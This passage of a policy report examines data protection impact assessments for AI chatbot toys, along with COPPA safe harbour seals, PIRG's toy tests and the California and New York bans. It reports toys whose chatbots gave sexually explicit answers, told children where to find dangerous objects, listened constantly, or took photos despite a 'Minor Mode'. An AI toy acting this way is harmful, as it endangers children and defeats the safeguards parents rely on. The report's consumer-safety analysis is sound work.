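The likelihood of a console breach starts at 3, given Bondu's open console. Better access checks make a breach less likely, but any breach could still put a child in danger, so its severity stays at 4. The likelihood of the misleading note starts at 4 because small children often complain of stomach aches. The visitor's risk falls only a little because families will forget to turn on guest mode.

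A modest score does not make processing lawful. For example, recording the visitor without her parents' consent is still a problem under COPPA.

Multiplying the scores gives a remote chance of danger (1 × 4) the same result as an almost certain annoyance (4 × 1), so the maker should discuss every risk with a severity of 4 separately. Because a team in a hurry to launch can lower a 3 to a 2, someone with no stake in the launch date should review the reasons behind each number.

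### When to consult the regulator

If a high risk remains after all the measures, Article 36 requires the maker to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing the data. None of the three risks above stays high. But suppose the maker wants the bear to detect distress in a child's voice and alert her parents. The software would often be wrong, and the alert could reach the adult who is frightening her. If the maker cannot bring the feature's risk score below 12, it must consult the authority or drop the feature.

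The authority has eight weeks to respond and can take another six for a complex case, so the maker should write by 26 July at the latest to get an answer before a launch on 1 November. The authority can also pause these periods while it waits for information, which could delay the answer further. The authority can give advice, demand changes or prohibit the processing.

The maker has to review the DPIA when the risks change. A new AI model supplier, an added camera or an edition for younger children would each be a reason for a review.

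### Data protection by design

Article 25 requires the controller to build the GDPR's principles into a product and to ensure that, by default, it processes only the data each purpose needs. For the bear, this means memory, recordings for training and optional statistics all start switched off.

The duty to children that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created is in Article 25 of the UK GDPR. When a provider chooses its safeguards, it must take account of the "children's higher protection matters":

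- how best to protect and support children when they use the service
- children's need for specific protection, since they may know less than adults about the risks and about their rights
- the way children's needs change as they grow and develop

The maths app's maker would struggle to meet this duty with one design for all its users. The app could instead read a one-sentence explanation aloud to an eight-year-old, and let a 14-year-old see his own estimates and ask for a new test. The Act requires the maker to consider these matters but does not prescribe a result, so the DPIA is the natural place for the maker to show that it considered them.

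### What outside checks can show

A DPIA is the maker's own account of its product. Outsiders can test parts of that account, and each method has a blind spot.

| Check | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Security test | Flaws such as an open staff console | Flaws that a later update introduces |
| Recording of network traffic | Which servers the toy contacts, and when | What those companies do with the data |
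| Audit of contracts and deletion records | Whether suppliers agreed to delete data, and whether deletion ran | Copies that nobody recorded |
| Consumer group's test | How the toy behaves in ordinary use | How often a problem occurs, and what happens on the servers |

A California law signed in September will require chatbot developers to publish a child safety risk assessment every year and submit their products to independent audits, according to Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026).

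### Safe harbour programmes and privacy seals

Six industry-run safe harbour programmes, including kidSAFE and PRIVO, had the FTC's approval when it amended the Rule in 2025. A programme's guidelines must protect children at least as well as the Rule does. The programme must review each member at least once a year and discipline those that break its guidelines. The law treats a member that follows the guidelines as complying with most of the Rule, which gives companies a strong reason to join.

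The 2025 amendments require the programmes to disclose more. Each must publish a list of its members and of every website or service it has certified, updated every six months. Its annual report to the FTC must now describe its business model, name members that have left and include consumers' complaints about members. Every three years, it must describe to the FTC the technology it uses to assess members. Its yearly reviews must also cover members' security as well as their privacy policies.

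These duties respond to a conflict of interest, since members pay the programme that inspects them. Two past cases suggest that the conflict matters. In 2014 TRUSTe, which runs a safe harbour programme, paid $200,000 to settle FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it promised for its privacy seals. Another programme, run by Aristotle, left the scheme in 2021 after FTC staff raised concerns about how it monitored members.

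Miko, which makes a robot for ages 5 to 10, described its product as "kidSAFE+ COPPA certified" in a statement quoted in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). The seal means that a programme reviewed the service against COPPA's standards. It does not prove that the company's servers are secure today, that the product complies with the GDPR or that the robot gives children suitable answers. A buyer should look up the exact toy and app on the programme's public list, because a company may have certified only one of its products.

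### PIRG's toy tests

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, has published an annual toy safety report for four decades and first tested AI toys in 2025. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four: Curio's Grok rocket, FoloToy's Kumma bear, Miko 3 and Robot MINI. Robot MINI would not stay connected to the internet, so they could fully test only the other three. They examined inappropriate content, features that encourage long use, privacy and parental controls, using both short exchanges and conversations of ten minutes to an hour.

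One of the three toys recorded only while someone held a button, Miko 3 waited for a wake phrase, and the third listened constantly and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation. Murray and colleagues also had trouble finding out which AI companies received the speech. Curio named OpenAI and Perplexity only in its fine print, and Miko's packaging did not identify a model. OpenAI told PIRG that children under 13 may not use its models, but that business customers must keep minors safe and that it monitors for violations. OpenAI did not explain why toy makers may offer its models to three-year-olds.

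In 2026 PIRG tested seven chatbot toys. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that Curio's Grok and Ropet's Kamomo, a robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were on. Kamomo also photographed a researcher unexpectedly, even in its "Minor Mode", which Ropet says prevents new photos. Two other toys, from GoLabs and Alilo, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects.

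The manufacturers' responses had mixed results. FoloToy suspended sales for a time after the 2025 report, and in 2026 its bear cut off inappropriate conversations. Alilo promised a "rigorous and detailed" review in December 2025, but PIRG judged its fix insufficient. Miko said the 2026 report credited it with the most consistent safeguards. PIRG's researchers noted improvements in the Miko 3, and parents can now turn its chatbot off completely, according to Giella.

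PIRG's sample is too small to show how common these problems are, and the researchers were adults who deliberately raised difficult subjects. Their prompting matters little for the privacy findings, because the toys listened and took photos without it. Common Sense Media rated the overall risk of AI toys "Unacceptable" after its own tests. The failure of Minor Mode is the most useful result for a maker writing a DPIA, because a DPIA should count a safeguard only after someone has tried to make it fail.

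### California's SB 867 and New York's ban

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 867 on 10 September 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) prohibits anyone from making or selling a toy that includes a companion chatbot, offering one to a retailer or holding one for sale. The ban starts on 1 January 2027 and ends on 1 January 2031. It depends on two definitions:

- A toy is a "physical product designed, marketed, or manufactured" for play by children under 16.
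- A companion chatbot is an AI system that converses in natural language, gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by seeming human and sustaining a relationship over several conversations.

The law excludes customer service bots, video game characters that discuss only the game, and voice assistants in speakers if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion.

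The example bear is clearly covered, because it talks freely with small children and remembers earlier conversations. If the bear had no memory, its maker could argue that it cannot sustain a relationship, but a cuddly character that comforts a child might still meet the child's social needs. The maths app is not covered, because software is not a physical product. If its maker put the same exercises into a small robot that chatted with pupils like a friend, coverage would depend on whether the robot was for play.

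Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal costs, and their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 867* (2026) explains that the bill takes these remedies from California's existing law on companion chatbots. It is unclear whether merely paying for an illegal toy would count as an injury.

New York followed on 24 November with a five-year ban that takes effect on 22 February 2027, too late for the holiday season, as Hughes (2026) notes in *Sale of AI-enabled children's toys to be banned in NY*. It covers toys for children aged 12 and under. Under the New York State Senate bill *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for each violation without proving that anyone was hurt. The ban applies to every seller, but the penalty clause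 mentions only an "operator", meaning a business that provides the AI companion in the toy. A shop that only stocks the toy could argue that the clause does not apply to it.

### Reasons for the ban and objections to it

The sponsors of California's bill for a moratorium on AI toys want time to write safety standards. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, calls it a "pause button" in his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor's Desk*. Children Now, the advocacy group behind the bill, argued that young children tend to think conversational AI has human knowledge and authority, and may follow its advice when it is wrong. California's paediatricians' association added that children can become emotionally dependent on a machine that imitates empathy. The Senate passed the bill unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1.

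Some of the objections concern text that the legislature later changed. In March 2026 the Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* (2026) warned that the bill could reach tutoring tools and online learning platforms, because it covered any product for play by under-18s. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) show that lawmakers lowered the age to 16 and limited the final text to physical products, which excludes learning apps and websites. A talking robot that teaches through play could still be banned, so the objection still partly applies.

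Lawmakers also widened the definition to count how a company markets the toy, whereas an earlier draft depended on what the manufacturer "designed or intended". Daily Voice reports that campaigners found many Amazon listings that promoted AI toys for children as young as three but set the official age at 16 to 18. Under the final wording, the official age would not exempt those sellers.

Retailers asked to be liable only if they knowingly sold a banned toy. The legislature did not add that condition, so a retailer cannot rely on the supplier's assurance that a toy has no companion chatbot.

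Two of the Reason Foundation's other objections apply equally to the final law. The first is that a ban treats a toy with strong safeguards like one with none, which removes the reason to compete on safety in California. The second is that a ban only postpones the question of standards. SB 867 does not require anyone to study these toys or draft rules before 2031. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* mentions a task force, but the bill text does not create one. The sponsors can fairly answer that parents should not have to wait for standards while companies test products on their children. Their case would be stronger if the laws had set a deadline for writing the standards.

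### Amazon and other retailers

Amazon acted before either ban began. On 23 November 2026 more than 150 organisations and experts, who had found over 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling such toys until independent tests showed they were safe. On 2 December Fairplay announced that Amazon was removing most of those it had listed, including toys from Miko, Curio, Ropet, GoLabs and Alilo, according to Tangermann's *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of “Chucky”-Like Incidents* (2026). Amazon told PIRG that brands selling AI toys must now get approval in advance and meet additional safety and privacy requirements. It will not sell the toys in California once the ban applies, according to KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns*.

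Fairplay said that a few toys had slipped through and that eBay had not followed suit. Walmart says it blocks children's AI and internet-connected toys that do not meet its certification requirements. EconoTimes' *Amazon Tightens AI Toy Rules After Child-Safety Investigations* (2026) mentions that Walmart and Macy's made similar moves about two weeks before Amazon.

A large retailer can remove a toy from sale across the country in days, even if a regulator would struggle to fine its foreign maker, but it can reverse that decision just as quickly. Fairplay complains that Amazon has not made clear how it will approve toys in future. Amazon removed Miko's products along with those that did worst in PIRG's tests, so a maker cannot yet tell which improvements would get its toy back on sale. Makers can still sell through their own websites, as FoloToy does.

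For such a review, the bear's maker could offer its DPIA, a recording of the bear's network traffic and the results of a recent security test. A retailer would learn more by asking every brand for these than by relying on a privacy seal.

### The EU's Toy Safety Regulation

The EU regulates AI toys but does not ban them as a category. Its new Toy Safety Regulation entered into force on 1 January 2026 and will apply from 1 August 2030, replacing a 2009 directive. Manufacturers will have to assess a toy's hazards before selling it. For digital toys, this includes risks to children's mental health, which the current directive does not expressly mention. For example, the maker of a talking bear would have to consider whether a child could swallow its eyes and whether the child might become distressed when it stops talking.

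Each toy will also need a digital product passport, an electronic record that customs officers and shoppers can open to check the toy's compliance. The regulation leaves personal data to the GDPR, security to the Cyber Resilience Act and most AI-specific duties to the AI Act. A safety assessment under the regulation will therefore not replace a DPIA, although the maker can use the same tests for both. Until August 2030, authorities must rely on the older directive and these other laws.

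### What a ban and data protection duties can each prevent

| Problem | Sales ban | Data protection duties |
|---|---|---|
| A new bear records a child | Prevents it, unless the family buys the bear elsewhere | Allow it on conditions, and limit what the maker keeps |
| The bear gives dangerous advice, or a child grows too attached to it | Prevents it in new toys | Do little, unless the maker uses the child's data to keep her playing |
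| A stranger steals conversations from bears already sold | No effect | Make theft less likely and leave less to steal |
| A learning app misuses a child's answers | No effect, because an app is not a toy | Restrict the use and let parents have the data deleted |
| An overseas seller ignores the law | Retailers can remove the listing, but parcels may still arrive | Regulators can sue but may collect nothing, as with Apitor |

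A ban is most useful against harms that privacy notices and parental consent cannot prevent, such as a toy bear telling a four-year-old how to light a match. It is broader than necessary for excessive data collection, much of which the maker could fix with a push-to-talk button, a short retention period and a better contract. Data protection duties can require those changes, but they depend on makers complying and on regulators, who usually act after the harm has occurred.

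SB 867 stops new sales but lets Californian families keep and use the bears they already own. Germany's law on disguised listening devices, by contrast, forbade families to keep the Cayla doll. On 1 January 2027 the maker will still hold the Californian children's transcripts and the facts stored about them. It must keep securing these data, deleting them on schedule and answering parents' requests. If it leaves the state and shuts the service down there, it will no longer need the data and must delete them.
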